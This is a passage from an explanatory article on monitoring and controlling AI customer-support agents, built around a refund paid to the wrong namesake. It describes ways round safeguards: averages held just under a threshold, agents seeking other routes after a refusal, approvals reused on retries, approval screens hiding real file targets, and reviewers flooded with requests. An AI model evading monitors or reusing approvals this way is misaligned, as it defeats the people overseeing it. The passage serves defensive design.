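2. It reads the email address that the customer entered in the chat form.
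3. It asks the identity system which email address the refunded account had before the chat began.
4. It reports the refund if the two addresses differ.

In the running case, the form contains email address A and account 00059077 has email address B, so the program reports that the person who wrote in is not the person refunded. Ordinary alarms did not go off because the namesake's records all agreed with each other, but the email address on the form came from outside those records. Comparing postal addresses after the chat would not have worked, because the agent had already changed the namesake's postal address.

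The same program can make other comparisons.

| Comparison | Error it finds |
|---|---|
| Closed complaints against refunds | A complaint closed without the promised refund |
| Refunds against charges | A refund of a charge that had no duplicate |
| Refunds within one trace | A second payment after a retry |
| Address changes against the chat's email address | A change to a stranger's record |

Some mismatches are harmless, because people have several email addresses or write on behalf of a parent. If 30 of the firm's 1,000 daily cases had a harmless mismatch and the agent picked the wrong customer in another 10, staff would review about 40 cases to find those 10. If the agent made only one such mistake a day, they would review 31 cases to find it.

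A nightly check would find the day's 10 errors before they grew to 90 over nine days. Running the check before each refund would catch errors before the firm paid out any money, but it would delay refunds to the 30 honest customers. A reasonable compromise is to check before the refund when the name search returned more than one customer, and overnight in all other cases.

### Monitoring averages

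Some losses are visible only across many cases. O'Reilly describes a customer-retention agent that learns to offer everyone the maximum permitted discount of 15%. The policy gate correctly allows each offer, but a thousand of them can wipe out the profit. O'Reilly proposes attaching an identifier to every decision, storing each decision with its outcome and the data behind it, and querying the past seven days. If an agent's average discount exceeds 14.5%, the software suspends the agent until a person steps in.

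An agent could stay within this threshold by giving 15% to nine customers out of ten and 10% to the tenth. Its average would be exactly 14.5%, and the query flags only higher averages.

A weekly average also reacts slowly. If an agent that used to average 8% starts giving everybody 15%, with the same number of discounts each day, the seven-day average takes six and a half days to reach the 14.5% threshold. At 100 discounts a day, the agent grants 650 before the alarm. A threshold of 12% would shorten the delay to four days but raise more false alarms, for instance when a rival has cut its prices and large discounts make sense. The published query also sets no minimum number of decisions, so an agent whose only discount that week was a justified 15% would be suspended.

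*Agentic API Security* (Bradshaw, 2026) recommends building the baseline for normal behaviour from agents' runs instead of people's sessions. Issuing 1,000 refunds in a day would be alarming for a support worker but normal for the firm's agent.

Averages and daily totals can't reveal the refund to the namesake. The firm could instead use the traces to count how often a search returns two customers and the agent changes a record without searching again or asking a question. The agent should never do this, so a single instance justifies an alert.

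### Limits that stop a chain

Monitors usually react after the calls have gone through. Caps limit how far a chain can run in the first place. The firm in the example might choose these:

| Cap | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 3 per step | Endless rewording of a rejected request |
| Refunds | 1 per case | Splitting a large refund into small ones |
| Money | £150 per case | A single large loss |
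| Writes | 4 per case | Changes to records unrelated to the task |
| All refunds | 1,100 a day | A faulty update that affects many chats |

The first setting follows O'Reilly, which suggests ending a task and passing it to a person after three attempts fail the gate's checks. Without a cap, an agent can keep spending money on model output without getting closer to an acceptable request.

The refund to the namesake stays within every cap, since the agent made one refund of £120 and four writes. Caps limit the size of a loss but don't show whether a call is right. Trusted software should store the counts outside the agent's own text, because a crash or a summary may reset any counts kept in that text.

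The daily cap is harder to set because complaints about double charges often have a common cause. If complaints arrived independently, a daily count that averages 1,000 would exceed 1,100 on only about one day in a thousand, and a cap of 1,100 would allow at most 100 extra refunds, or £12,000, on an average day. But if a billing fault charged 5,000 people twice, that cap would stop refunds on the day customers most needed them. Staff need a quick way to confirm the fault and raise the limit.

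A circuit breaker is a rule that cuts off an agent's access when a measure crosses a limit and keeps it off until a person restores it. Both the daily cap and the discount query can trigger one. The breaker has to cover every operation that moves money, because agents look for another route after a refusal (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). An agent that can no longer issue refunds might credit the customer's next bill instead.

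The firm can also revoke an agent's credentials during a task. Bradshaw recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential, limited to the task, which the firm can cancel without locking out an employee. Because a cancelled token may keep working until it expires, the firm should also block the agent at the policy gate, which takes effect at the next call.

Some situations don't require a complete stop. Besides rollback, Tallam lists five ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the values in a call, or defer the call until a condition is met. For example, if the firm suspected a fault in its refunds, it could withdraw the refund permission and let the agent keep looking up orders.

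### Half-finished work

If the 1,000 chats are spread over an eight-hour day and last five minutes each, about ten are in progress when a breaker trips. One of those customers might have her refund but still have an open complaint and her old address on file.

The harness should wait for the replies to calls it has already sent. Breaking the connection would not cancel them, and the firm would not know whether they had succeeded, as with a timeout. The harness can then release any reservations, mark each case as interrupted and give staff the trace. If the customer was owed her refund, staff would normally finish the job by changing the address. Compensating for a completed call makes sense only if the trace shows that the call was wrong.

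The ten interrupted chats are a smaller problem than the cases that arrive while the agent is stopped. If the breaker trips at midday, about 500 more cases will arrive that afternoon, and at ten minutes each they would take staff 83 hours. A firm without that much spare staff time will be tempted to set its breaker thresholds so high that they rarely trip, or to restart the agent before anyone has found the cause.

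### Human approval with numbers

Companies often respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve what the agent does. How much work that creates depends on what they ask the person to approve.

| What staff approve | Decisions a day | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All four writes in 1,000 cases | 4,000 | About 33 hours |
| Each case once | 1,000 | About 8 hours |
| The riskiest 2% of cases, once each | 20 | 10 minutes |

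The first option would occupy more than four full-time workers. The last would take only an hour even at three minutes a case, which leaves time for careful work. If 20 searches a day each return two customers, as assumed earlier, those 20 cases could be the risky 2%, and they would include every mix-up like the one in the running example.

A rule for selecting cases misses errors that its authors didn't foresee. The firm can look for these by also checking a random sample of the cases the rule didn't select. If 1% of those 980 cases were wrong and staff checked ten a day, they would find an error about every ten days.

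### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on how people review agents comes from programming, where coding agents ask users for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

According to the software site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

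Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace most approvals in a product it sells, and Hyrax doesn't explain how the testers were chosen. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to dismiss. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to ask for changes.

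*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. The study covered only reported problems, so it can't show how often approval works.

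*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes from programmers' own accounts that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, and don't necessarily mean that users trust the agent more. It suggests that an approval request should show whether the user could reverse the action. A support desk could mark a refund as hard to recover and a case note as easy to correct.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, some of which is used by each referral. Extra referrals improve oversight up to a point and then make it worse. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with needless requests before sending the harmful one. Both findings come from a mathematical model, and Turan presents them as reasons to run a study with people.

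A second model can reduce the number of actions that people must approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions before a user study. It allowed 8 and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. That is a good result, but on a very small set. At a support desk, ordinary code can identify many of the risky cases, such as those with two matching customers.

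### Binding an approval to exact values

Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong action if the screen doesn't show what will happen. In 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that a malicious software project could redirect file operations in six coding assistants to files outside the project. In several cases the approval request hid the real target, although the agent had identified it as dangerous in its reasoning.

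The refund by cheque described earlier could go to the wrong address in the same way. If the address changed after a supervisor approved "£120 by cheque to the address on file", the approval would still cover the payment, even though the supervisor never saw the new address.

The remedy is to bind the approval to exact values:

1. Ordinary code replaces vague terms such as "the address on file" with the actual account, charge, amount and destination.
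2. It shows these values to the reviewer, along with the email address from the chat and the number of customers who matched the search.
3. When the reviewer approves, it stores a fingerprint of the values with the approval.
4. Just before the refund, the policy gate computes the fingerprint of the actual request and refuses the call if the two differ.
5. The gate marks the approval as used.

Once the supervisor approves a refund, billing must pay it to the destination in the request, without looking up the address again. The code must build the approval screen from the request itself, because a summary by the agent would repeat the agent's mistakes. If the screen said only "refund the customer £120", the supervisor would have no way to notice a mix-up between two customers with the same name.

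The fifth step needs a permanent count of how often each approval has been used, kept outside the agent's text. Shah and Kathrotia report that Xu and colleagues found an agent could act on one approval several times when it replanned, retried, delegated a task or resumed after a crash. Single-use tokens didn't prevent this, because the agent received a new token each time. The solution was for the system that issued the tokens to keep the count.

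Even an exact approval can show the reviewer too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that people who approve one action at a time can't see when a permitted action completes something the user has forbidden. It recommends showing the reviewer the combined consequence of the actions and a restatement of what the user wanted. For the cheque, the screen could add that the address changed three minutes ago. Binding ensures that only the approved payment goes out, but it can't correct a reviewer who approves the wrong account.

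### Tests of audit records

Shah and Kathrotia built a small harness and ran 240 multi-step tasks to test whether their fuller record helps find faults. Half the runs were sound, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, including a false source, a condition lost in a summary and an approval reused after a rollback. They compared their record with a log of tool calls and with a standard format from OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does.

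| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New record, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New record, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry format led to many false alarms because it didn't record approvals, so legitimate sensitive actions looked suspicious. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that show which data led to which output, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. When they instead removed the fields for approvals and restored states, it fell to 65.0%. These results support recording the data an agent relied on, even though that is the hardest part to record.

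The result is weaker evidence of how the record would perform in practice. Shah and Kathrotia designed the record and chose the faults, and the record has a field for each kind of fault they planted. None of the faults was an accidental mix-up between two customers. The record would preserve the two search results in such a case, but someone would still have to write the check that compares them with the chat. The test produced no false alarms in 120 sound runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 25 cases a day at the invented firm. Shah and Kathrotia call for tests with live models in real companies.

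In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, a monitor that checked recorded runs against general rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the older logs lacked approvals and times. At that rate, the firm would have 293 needless alarms a day, and at three minutes each, staff would spend almost 15 hours on them. That many alarms would cause the same fatigue as too many approval requests.

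### Who answers for the chain

A trace can show which step went wrong without establishing who should be held responsible. In the running example, the identity team can show that its search correctly returned two people, and the billing team can show that it paid a valid request. The support team can point out that the agent had permission for everything it did.

The firm as a whole is responsible to the customer, at least in the case described in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about a discount. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. That chatbot only answered a question, whereas an agent may act through several companies' systems, with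 each company controlling only part of the chain. A Singapore working group published a discussion paper on that problem in May 2026.

Companies often don't make clear who is responsible for AI. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites two surveys from 2025. In one, a third of 2,025 office workers did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. In the other, a third of companies had no individual role accountable for AI. An article published by the University of Georgia, *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, predicts that responsibility will fall to the chief information officer, who can't directly change how other departments work.

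There are two main proposals for assigning responsibility. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each segment, from configuring the model to connecting its tools and deploying it. GitLab's *Decide where human judgment stays* recommends making one named person, not a team or a role, accountable for the result. The workshop mainly considered the legal liability of different companies, whereas GitLab, which sells software to developers, is advising a single organisation.

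If the three departments in the running example divided responsibility only by system, nobody would be responsible for this error. It arose between a correct search and a valid payment, so each team could truthfully report that its own part had worked. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, an executive at the software company Basware says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In this example, somebody has to own the handling of double-charge complaints from start to finish.

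The article adds that the owner needs the power to change or suspend the workflow. At the invented firm, the head of support could be that owner, but only if she could read the full trace and stop the agent's calls to identity and billing without first asking the departments that run them. The department heads would still be responsible for the checks in their own systems.

This also limits what the firm can fairly expect of the person who approves a refund. The executive quoted by ITPro holds reviewers responsible only for decisions they are actually able to make. A worker who had 30 seconds and saw only "refund the customer £120" could not have discovered the namesake, so whoever designed the screen and set the pace is responsible for that approval.
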